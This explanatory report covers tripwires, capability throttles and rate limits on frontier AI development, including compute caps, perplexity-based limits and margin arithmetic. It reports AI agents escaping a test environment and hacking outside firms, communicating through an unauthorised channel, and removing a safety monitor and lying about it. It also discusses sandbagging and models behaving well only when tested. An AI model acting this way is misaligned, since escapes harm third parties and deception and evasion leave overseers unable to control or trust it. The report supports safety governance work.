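# Tripwires, capability throttles and rate limits on frontier AI development

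## What tripwires, throttles and rate limits are

Tripwires, throttles and rate limits are rules for slowing or stopping the development of the most capable artificial intelligence systems. A tripwire is a condition, stated in advance, that obliges someone to act once they observe it. For example, a company might promise to stop training a model if tests show that it can help a novice build a biological weapon. A throttle slows the growth of AI capability without stopping it, for example by capping the number of chips a company may devote to research. A rate limit is a throttle that sets a maximum per unit of time, such as a cap on new capability per year. These rules are aimed at frontier developers, the few companies (including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) that train the most capable current models.

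The rate limits in this report restrict how fast a company may build stronger models. Software engineers also use "rate limit" for a cap on how many requests a customer may send to an online service each minute, which leaves the company free to build stronger models as fast as it can.

### How a frontier model is made, and where a limit could act

A frontier model starts as a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. During pretraining, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the network while an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the network better at predicting what comes next. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. Developers call this processing work compute and measure it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.

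Pretraining is probably the easiest stage for an outsider to limit, because it needs so much hardware. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in a 2026 essay that any effort at restraint has real leverage because the industry depends on compute from one very specific supply chain. A rule at this stage could cap the FLOP used in a single run or require a permit before the run begins.

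In reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, the developer gives the model tasks, such as repairing a program or proving a theorem, scores its attempts, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A cap on pretraining alone does not restrict this stage, so a limit might apply to the total compute used in both stages, or require the developer to pause training at fixed intervals and test the model.

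Most tripwires rely on measurements from testing. Staff, and sometimes outsiders, check what the model can do in areas such as hacking and biology, and whether it stays within its instructions. The tests can themselves be dangerous. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents (models that act on a computer without step-by-step direction) had escaped a locked test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A limit could therefore also set the security that a developer must have in place before testing.

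Limits can also apply to two kinds of use, internal deployment and release. In internal deployment, the developer's own staff use the model, often before release, to write code and run experiments for the next model. A limit could cap the share of the company's chips that the model may use for this work, or impose a waiting period before it may help build its successors. Release gives customers access to the model, and a deployment limit restricts who gets access and what they may do with it.

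In practice the stages overlap. Companies test models before training is finished, and they use one model to help build the next while customers are still getting used to the last. A limit on one stage can push work into the others.

### The four parts of a limit

Each of these policies needs a measurement, a threshold, a response, and a condition for lifting the response. In a hypothetical example of a tripwire that switches on a throttle, a developer has a fixed set of programming tasks, each of which would take a skilled engineer a week. It promises that if a new model completes half of them, the model may use no more than 5% of the company's chips for internal research. The cap stays until outside examiners plant 100 attempts at sabotage and find that the company's monitoring catches at least 95. The measurement is the share of tasks completed, the threshold is one half, the response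 is the 5% cap, and the condition for lifting it is catching at least 95 of the 100 attempts.

Each part can fail on its own. The test may understate the model's abilities, because better prompting and tools often improve its performance (researchers call this shortfall the elicitation gap). The threshold of one half may be too high, in which case the model becomes dangerous before it reaches the threshold. Management may waive the cap when a rival is close behind, though a hard tripwire prevents this by making the response automatic. If nobody wrote down the conditions for lifting the cap, it could lapse in a month or become permanent.

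Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay on AI's growing role in AI research, similarly says that any credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates. The adjudicator is easy to forget, but in the invented example somebody has to rule on whether a task that the model nearly finished counts.

Lines and lifting conditions need not be technical. *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a rule that each company must incur less than a 1% existential risk per month. An assessor would judge the risk, and the forecasters concede that this judgement is subjective. An October 2025 statement by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, sought a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in, as *What open letters have been written about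 AI safety?* records. Someone would have to decide when each of those two conditions had been met.

When a throttle applies continuously, the threshold is also the response. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on the total compute that AI companies use for internal research and development. The cap itself limits their use, so reaching it doesn't need to trigger a separate response. Such a throttle still needs rules for when it starts and ends.

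### Why speed is a concern of its own

The argument for treating the speed of AI progress as a separate concern from what AI systems can do is that testing a model and building safeguards for it take time, and faster progress leaves less time between one model and the next. Carlsmith says developers fail if they lack the time, at each stage, to make the next stage's systems safe. He thinks handing safety research to AI helps a lot, but that it still matters how long the AI has.

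Anthropic reports that the length of task models can complete on their own, measured by how long a person would need, used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. If a developer tests twice a year, task length now grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between tests, up from 2^(6/7), or about 1.8, at the old pace. If today's model can complete 12-hour tasks, the model at the next test will manage about 34 hours instead of 22. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has to set it lower or test more often.

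The tests are also running out of tasks that are long enough. METR, a nonprofit that measures these task lengths, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, which was close to the most METR could measure without new tasks.

AI progress seems to have accelerated. An April 2026 report, summarised in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics. But Epoch AI, a research institute, attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A speed-up from one new technique doesn't prove that AI is speeding up its own development.

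That possibility is called recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. Nobody has a full loop running, but Anthropic has evidence of a partial one. Its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. On a recurring test in which the model must make a small AI training program run faster, the average speed-up rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

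The models' judgement about what to do next lags behind their ability to carry out the work. Anthropic asked its models for a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off on a detour. Mythos Preview beat the human 64% of the time, with another copy of Claude as judge. At 127 moments when the human had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. These figures are Anthropic's own, and the company concedes that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in its account.

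There is also a limit to how much partial automation can speed up work. By Amdahl's law, if AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole job goes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Even if AI did 90% of the work instantly, the whole job would go only ten times faster. Anthropic has already run into this limit, since human review of code has become a bottleneck. This is reassuring about speed but less so about safety, because a company in a hurry has a strong incentive to automate review too, and review is one of the places where people catch mistakes.

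In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), whether progress in a full loop speeds up or slows down depends on how fast new ideas become harder to find and how fast AI improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Let *T* be the time AI takes to first double its own boost to research, and let *b* be the ratio of each doubling time to the one before. If *b* is below 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and an infinite series of them would take a total time of *T*/(1 − *b*). With *b* = 0.7, that is about 3.3 times the first doubling time, although real limits would intervene before the end. If *b* is above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

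In the model's median case, *b* is about 1.2, so better taste alone produces no runaway. In 38% of simulations, *b* falls below 1. These figures leave out growth in chips and further gains in coding, both of which would speed up progress. They also rest partly on what the forecasters call intuitive guesses, so the 38% is best read as meaning only that a runaway could easily happen.

### Two milestones

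The same model defines two milestones that other proposals have since adopted. One is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. This means that a project that dismissed all its human coders and gave the AI 5% of its compute would progress as fast as one with human coders and no AI. Claude's 80% share of merged code falls well short of this, because engineers still direct and review the work.

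Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An AI meets the working definition if, with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States. It must be able to do any 10% of these jobs at once on half of the country's AI compute, but it need not do all of them at once.

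The gap between the milestones matters when deciding where to place a tripwire. An Automated Coder speeds up experiments, but people still choose them. Once AI also matches the research taste of the best human researchers, the work no longer needs people. Superintelligence lies beyond both milestones. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30% chance that getting there from Automated Coder would take less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. In "AI 2040: Plan A", a scenario that Rodriguez and Cox describe, the world pauses at top-expert-dominating AI in the mid-2030s.

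### Where the ideas came from

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed "stunting" and "tripwires" as ways to control a powerful machine. Stunting meant restricting the system's faculties or its access to information, for instance by running it on slow hardware. Tripwires were diagnostic tests, perhaps run without the system's knowledge, that would shut it down at signs of dangerous activity. Bostrom had in mind a builder guarding against a single machine, whereas most later proposals put the obligation on the builder.

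In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter urging all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter set a threshold (GPT-4's power) and a response (the pause), but it offered no way to tell before training whether a system would cross the threshold, and the labs did not pause.

Two months later, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested a rate limit. The leading efforts could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year, and an international authority could inspect any effort above a threshold of capability or compute. The proposal included no figure for the rate and no unit for measuring it.

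Researchers meanwhile began tying pauses to test results. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early such scheme, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Companies then published their own versions. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each names capability thresholds and the safeguards that a model must have once it reaches them. Policy writers call this an if-then commitment.

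### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape, employees of the leading labs published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and governance needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures a day later and noted endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic. Willison (2026) gives 1,324 by early August. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. One tally, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, estimated that only 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed.

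Critics outside the labs wanted more. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, called the statement "softpedaling" and doubted that the security measures it mentions would help once recursive self-improvement began in earnest. In a September letter, state lawmakers behind three frontier-AI laws went beyond the request for tools and called on the labs to begin working together on pacing (New York State Assembly, 2026).

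The 70 public comments in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the site's list, show that the signers don't agree among themselves either. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, fears every path he can see that lacks a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks pacing could do more harm than good without proper care, but he signed because he thinks a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis.

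They also disagree about the design. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wants the labs to build mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved, while his colleague Luke Drago warns that many proposals for a pause would concentrate control of AI in a few hands. Dawn Song of Meta objects to arbitrary thresholds that miss the true risk. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI points out that rules covering only public models could drive the most advanced capabilities into private systems, slowing access "without slowing the frontier". Grace Atwood of Anthropic takes slowing down to mean moving more of the industry's effort into safety rather than doing less research. Lauren Deason, an evaluations engineer at Meta, supported the effort but wrote that much more clarity was needed on what the ability to pace the frontier means.

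## What a tripwire measures

Every tripwire depends on something people can observe. Most proposals measure what a model can do, but others count training compute, score general ability, estimate how much of the research AI is doing, or look for incidents. AI Futures Project's 1% rule uses an assessor's estimate of the risk, which has to draw on some mixture of these. The measurements differ most in timing. A developer can count compute before training begins, while an incident comes to light only after something has gone wrong.

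### Dangerous abilities

The companies' existing tripwires mostly concern dangerous abilities and take the form of if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky describes the form in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024). If a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will if necessary delay deployment or development until they are. Karnofsky is not neutral, because he is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.

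The Carnegie Endowment, the think tank where he was a visiting scholar, also published a primer that works through one such commitment. If a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon, the developer may offer it only in a form that reliably keeps even a determined user from getting such advice. The developer must also keep the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both shouldn't even store the model.

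Tripwires appeal partly because people who disagree about the future can sign the same commitment. Someone who expects models to gain the triggering ability next year expects the safeguards to be required then, while someone who thinks models will never gain it expects to pay only for some testing. This compromise lasts only as long as both accept the test.

Karnofsky sets five criteria for a good tripwire. The AI ability it describes must have a plausible path to causing harm. The harm must be large, which he takes to mean a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. Safeguards must be hard to build, because a developer could add quick and cheap ones now. The ability should be one that might appear fairly soon. And the description must be precise enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone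 could run in practice. These criteria exclude many abilities. AI that helps with fraud, for example, might not meet the damage criterion, because banks would probably improve their detection after the first incidents.

Six candidates survive, each with a suggestion for how to test it:

| Ability | What the model would have to do | A demanding test |
|---|---|---|
| Basic chemical and biological weapons | Advise a college-educated non-expert as well as a human expert could | Novices attempt harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty, with and without the model |
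| Advanced chemical and biological weapons | Lift several mid-level state programmes to the standard of a top expert team in 2023 | People with some expertise attempt safe tasks that normally take the best experts |
| Cyber operations | Bring a mid-level state programme up to par with the top intelligence services in remote attacks | Experts use the model to attack organisations that have agreed to it |
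| Finding software vulnerabilities | Dramatically speed up the discovery of valuable new flaws | Vulnerability researchers get early access and see whether their rate of discovery rises |
| Persuasion | Dramatically increase the number of people persuaded per dollar | Professionals build an AI campaign and compare it with advertising or canvassing in a randomised trial |
| AI research | Do the work of a top company's capability teams at similar cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress | The model attempts researchers' real tasks, and the developer watches for acceleration |

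The case for some of these candidates is stronger than for others. For basic weapons, Karnofsky can point to the trillions of dollars that COVID-19 cost. For the cyber candidates, he can point to the 2017 NotPetya attack, which did an estimated $10 billion of damage, but he admits that the argument is probably weaker. Persuasion is a more unusual case, since the best response might be to let everyone use the model for it, so that people who break the rules gain no advantage. Crossing the persuasion tripwire would start a review rather than trigger a known safeguard.

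A test of a dangerous ability gives little warning, because developers can only run it once the model exists and could be stolen. Testing for the ability directly, with a limit eval, is also slow and expensive, so developers mostly rely on easier tests, such as written questions about biology. A model that fails the easy test would almost certainly fail the hard one, so the developer can continue. But passing shows little about whether the model has the dangerous ability, so the easy tests stop being useful at about the point when models might have it, unless someone has prepared harder ones.

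Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, proposes earlier warnings based on "precursory capabilities", the smaller abilities that a model needs before it can have the dangerous one. As a hypothetical example, a model that can carry out a whole cyberattack must first be able to map a network, find a flaw, write code to exploit it and recover when a step fails. A tripwire could go off when a model has three of these four abilities. This would cause more false alarms, because most precursors are ordinary skills that customers want, such as an agent's ability to recover from a failed step.

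### Training compute

Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will use before they start it. They can estimate it earlier than they can take any of the other measurements, and the result is less open to dispute. A common approximation for pretraining is 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP, where *N* is the number of adjustable numbers in the network and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it processes. Training a network with 500 billion adjustable numbers on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

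The figure is useful only to the extent that more compute means more ability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) says that efforts to regulate frontier AI in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China largely assume that more advanced systems will come from bigger pretraining runs. Caputo saw growing evidence that this approach was reaching its limits, and that companies were getting better results by having models reason for longer when they answer.

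The wall seems to have been temporary, at least at OpenAI. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz interprets figures OpenAI published in November 2026 as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, followed by large gains from GPT-5.3 onwards. But the models improved a great deal over that period through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and a regulator who watched only pretraining would have missed most of that improvement.

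A fixed compute line also allows more capable models as methods improve. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, then after three years a developer who stays just under a line of 10^26 FLOP can build what would once have taken 8 × 10^26. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks perplexity is a better measure than compute because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from efficiency. Any compute line or cap has to come down over time, and someone still has to measure ability to know by how much.

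### General ability as a single number

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score. It suits a rule about pace better than a rule about danger, because a model with a mediocre overall score can still be dangerously capable in biology. The score is also unavailable until the model is finished and someone has run the benchmarks.

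The index isn't very precise either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99, with a confidence interval from 151.54 to 158.38. If the best score rises by 15 points a year, that interval covers about five and a half months of progress. Two honest assessors could disagree for most of that time about whether the best score had passed a tripwire set at 155.

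Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is available much earlier. Developers track it throughout pretraining, before the model has learned to hold a conversation or use tools, and can forecast it fairly well from smaller training runs.

Before each token, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the whole text. This score is called the log-perplexity, cross-entropy loss or simply loss. Raising *e* to the power of the log-perplexity gives the perplexity.

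Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are about 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39. Their average, the log-perplexity, is about 1.04, which gives a perplexity of about 2.8. The model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A better model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/2 has a lower log-perplexity, about 0.69, and a lower perplexity, 2.

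### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a common yardstick for the industry. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that modern AI mostly harnesses the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a very large predictor, and that progress on better predictors is therefore the thing to watch. Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores to start, even though they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

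OpenAI measured its models on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it holds out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. It had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for over a year when a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be and concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them. That range corresponds to a perplexity of almost exactly 2.

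He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that the 0.68–0.70 window is an extrapolation, not his proposed limit. He hasn't proposed a number. According to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), the plan also doesn't settle what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it.

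Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses of the measure, which Mint's *Explained* reprints. Laboratories differ in the data they train and evaluate on, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. Longer reasoning drastically raises a model's ability without changing its perplexity. And nobody knows how low the score can go, because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable.

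The problem with reasoning is the most damaging for a tripwire. If Mowshowitz reads the scores correctly, a limit set a little below GPT-4's score would probably have stopped GPT-4.5, a larger model with better pretraining, and let through GPT-5.2, whose strength came from what OpenAI did after pretraining. But he notes some doubts about the data. OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that, but he is also unsure how much the lower perplexity contributed to the jump in mathematics, since everything about these models was improving at once.

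Evenly spaced limits would allow bigger and bigger jumps in ability as models approached the unknown floor. Suppose, for illustration, that no model could get below 0.60. The drop from 0.99 to 0.91 would then have closed about a fifth of the distance to the floor, while a drop from 0.80 to 0.70 would close half the remaining distance.

Comparing laboratories is at least partly an engineering problem, because different tokenisers cut the same text into different numbers of pieces, and longer pieces are harder to guess. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests scoring bits per byte instead of per token, which divides the total uncertainty by the size of the text. For example, one laboratory's model might split a 1,000-byte text into 250 tokens with a log-perplexity of 0.80 nats each, and another's might split it into 200 tokens at 0.95. The second model scores worse per token but better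 per byte, with 0.274 bits against 0.289.

Microsoft has shown that companies can compare models directly when they cooperate. Its MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's own evaluation data, about level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Mowshowitz. Microsoft could make this comparison because it uses OpenAI's tokeniser and had OpenAI's permission to use the data. A rival with neither could not do the same, and a shared test set would need new text that no company had trained on.

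A lower score doesn't guarantee more correct answers, either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a model that predicts one sequence confidently and correctly must give a very low perplexity to some other sequence that it gets wrong. The general problem, according to the paper, is that perplexity rewards confidence as well as accuracy. For example, suppose one model answers ten yes-or-no questions correctly with 55% confidence each time, and another gets nine right and one wrong with 99% confidence. Their log-perplexities are 0.60 and 0.47, so the model that made a mistake gets the better score.

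OpenAI as a company took up the proposal on 30 November. In its statement, it calls for evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. It considers perplexity, "our closest approximation of model IQ", the most promising basis for those thresholds when used alongside other evaluations. It says the conditions for passing the first threshold should concern monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. OpenAI also accepts that interpreting the standards will take some judgement, so the thresholds would not be hard tripwires.

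The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects some evidence that models with lower perplexity tend to be better at working without writing out any reasoning. Overseers who read the written reasoning would then see less of what the model is doing. This seems a better argument for a perplexity tripwire than the comparison with IQ, because it is about a specific safeguard that weakens as perplexity falls.

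Anthropic responded on 4 December with its own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the company's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which a complete pacing regime would need to make up for. He also stresses that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Both companies now publish the number, but they disagree on how much weight a limit should give it.

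### AI's share of AI research

The tripwire most directly tied to fears of runaway AI progress is the share of AI research that AI does. Karnofsky estimated in 2024 that the top teams each had at most a few hundred researchers and engineers, and that a model able to do their work could be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands more. His tripwire is AI that can do all the tasks of a leading company's main capability teams, or the equivalent, at similar total cost. He also treats it as an early warning for other fields, because AI developers have strong reasons to train models for their own work first and because software experiments give results faster than laboratory ones.

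Companies can easily report the share of work AI does, but that share is hard to interpret. Claude's 80% share of merged code at Anthropic, for example, is a share of lines, not of decisions. The amount of work also grows once AI can do it cheaply. If a team that used to run 100 experiments a month has its models run another 300 that nobody would have run before, AI now does 75% of the experiments but has replaced none of the original 100. The company also supplies the figures itself, and may have reason to inflate them for investors and to understate them once a tripwire depends on them.

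Karnofsky's alternative to counting shares is for a developer to watch for a dramatic acceleration in AI progress compared with 2022–2024. But Karnofsky's wording requires AI to have caused the acceleration, by whatever mechanism, and no one can establish that from a curve alone. Epoch AI dates the acceleration on its index to April 2024, when AI was doing little of the research.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how hard it can be to separate the causes of faster progress. According to Free Press Journal, Pachocki says in a footnote that the company's loss curve improved much faster that year, mainly because of long-term investment in research and compute and only partly because of automation. He adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. He thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could come in quick succession as soon as 2027. If he is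 right, a tripwire that requires clear evidence of acceleration may not go off until the acceleration is well under way.

### Incidents and observed misbehaviour

An incident shows what a system can do without anyone having to extrapolate from a test result to the real world. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026, so nobody needs to estimate whether they could. About 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR's investigation, which Exame cites. In October OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on its GPT-6 Astra model had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

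Incidents are the last tripwire to trigger, which is too late for the worst dangers. A small escape by a model may give useful warning of a large one, but no developer should wait for a small engineered pandemic. The number of incidents recorded also depends on how hard a company looks for them. If every disclosed incident delays development by a month, the company with the best monitoring loses the most time, and its managers have a reason to monitor less. An incident tripwire would need a duty to report, and probably a lighter response to incidents that the company finds and discloses itself.

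People also get used to incidents. Advocates of "retroactive" if-then commitments want developers to ask what they would have promised several years ago, when there was less pressure to continue, and then act as if they had promised it. A list of reasons to stop written in 2020 would surely have included hundreds of AI agents breaking into another company. The advocates argue that developers should respect such a limit even if nobody wrote it down before AI crossed it.

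An obvious objection is that people in 2020 knew less. They might also have listed fluent conversation with the public as a reason to stop, which most developers would now call a mistake. It is reasonable to revise a line after learning something, but the people revising it are usually the ones who want to carry on. A retroactive commitment at least forces them to say what they have learned since.

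### Why tests understate what a model can do

The elicitation gap affects all of these measurements except compute and perplexity, because the others depend on how a model performs when someone uses it. The mildest cause is weak elicitation, such as poor prompting. The remedy in the Carnegie Endowment's primer is to give experienced researchers the time and resources to get the best performance they can. Tests can also overstate a model's ability if it has memorised similar problems from its training data.

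Evaluators also can't test a model with techniques that nobody has invented yet. If GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were nearly level after pretraining, as the OpenAI scores suggest, most of the later model's gain came from methods that evaluators didn't have in 2023. No amount of effort with that year's prompts would have revealed it. A test result therefore measures what a model can do with the methods available at the time, and evaluators ought to retest old models when the methods improve. Retesting matters most for models whose weights are public or stolen, because the developer can't take the weights back.

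Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is harder to deal with. A model might do this if a good score would lead to restrictions. Sandbagging requires a willingness to deceive overseers, which the Astra agent showed when it removed a monitor and lied about it, though it wasn't sandbagging. Evaluators can respond by training the model further on the task, so that the training rewards its best answer. Perplexity might help too. Kaplan says that loss can forecast a model's strength, so a model that does far worse on a dangerous task than its loss would predict should be tested further.

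A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when people are evaluating or training them, and expects current methods of auditing their alignment to degrade further. Until recently, evaluators could hope to catch such behaviour by reading the model's written reasoning. Results collected by draganover suggest that this method will become less reliable, since a model that can do more work without writing out its reasoning can presumably also notice a test without mentioning it. Developers can also make tests look more like ordinary work and monitor real use, but before first use only the tests can help, and only if they imitate ordinary work very well. Pachocki wants shared standards for testing models, and for having outsiders or colleagues attack the safety argument, before a model's first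 use. Draganover wants every frontier laboratory to publish how long a task its models can do without visible reasoning, alongside their perplexity.

Benchmarks also saturate. Once models get nearly everything right, the test can't distinguish one that is just good enough from one that is far better. METR ran into this with Mythos Preview at 16 hours, and Pachocki thinks it now makes little sense to compare older and newer models on the same benchmarks, according to Hindustan Times. One remedy is Karnofsky's limit evals, which are as hard as anyone can practically make them. If a model passes them, he thinks the developer should assume a strong possibility that it has the dangerous ability and act accordingly.

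Developers can also leave a buffer and act when a model approaches the dangerous level, as the Carnegie Endowment's primer recommends. The buffer has to be large. Suppose the danger begins when a model can complete 40-hour tasks, and the developer tests twice a year. At the current pace, the length of tasks that models can complete grows by a factor of about 2.8 between tests. If better prompting and tools could double that length again, the buffer has to be a factor of about 5.7, which means setting the tripwire at seven-hour tasks.

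## Setting the line and acting when it is crossed

A developer that fears models capable of 40-hour tasks and sets its tripwire at seven-hour tasks has not allowed for the time it takes to respond. After a test shows that a model has crossed the line, people must confirm the result and put safeguards in place, while the developer's models keep improving. If the response takes a month, the margin has to cover seven months of growth instead of six, so the tripwire has to drop to about six-hour tasks.

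### How far below the danger

Task length grows by a constant factor, so the margin there is a factor too. The Epoch Capabilities Index rises by a roughly constant number of points, so the margin is a simple subtraction:

line = dangerous level − growth per month × (test interval + response time) − elicitation gap

The whole test interval counts because a developer's models might cross the line the day after a test, and nobody would know until the next one. The elicitation gap is subtracted because the score understates what the model can do.

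The best score on the index has been rising by about 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month. Suppose a developer tests every three months, needs one month to respond and assumes an elicitation gap of 3 points. The score would rise 5 points in those four months, and adding the gap makes the margin 8 points. If the danger began at 180, the developer would set the tripwire at 172.

Progress isn't that smooth, though. The score rose by about 6 points between OpenAI's o1-mini and its o1 in late 2024, which is nearly five months of average growth in one step. A developer's current model could be one point below the line and its next model five points above it. The margin therefore has to cover one step as well, which raises it to 14 points and lowers the tripwire to 166, more than eleven months before the danger at the average pace. This is cautious, because the average of 15 points a year already includes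 the steps. A margin of 9 points would be enough if 6-point steps came at regular intervals, since no four-month window could then contain more than one, but there is no guarantee that two won't come close together.

A developer can shrink the margin by testing more often. Monthly tests would cut it from the original 8 points to 5.5. A throttle that halved the growth rate would have the same effect, while doubling the growth rate would raise the margin to 13 points.

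Someone has to estimate the dangerous level itself, since the arithmetic does not provide it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes its levels in words. The High level is for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical level is for models that could open unprecedented new ones. Both require sufficient safeguards before release, and Critical models also require them during development.

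The High level works as an early warning for the Critical one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. By 7 August, OpenAI could no longer rule out that its upcoming model Astra was Critical. Six months is about 7.5 points of average progress. Its closeness to the 8 points in the example is a coincidence, because OpenAI's levels are not tied to the index and the warning could have been much shorter for a different danger.

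### False alarms and two-stage lines

A tripwire set low triggers early, and an imperfect test also triggers when there is no danger. Suppose 5% of the models a developer tests are dangerous, and its test flags 90% of those and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test flags 45 of the 50 dangerous ones and 95 of the 950 harmless ones, so about 32% of its 140 alarms are real.

Two in three of the test's alarms are false, even though it is right nine times in ten, because harmless models are much more common than dangerous ones. If half of all models were dangerous, 90% of the same test's alarms would be real. A test that seems oversensitive today may therefore deserve more trust as models become more capable.

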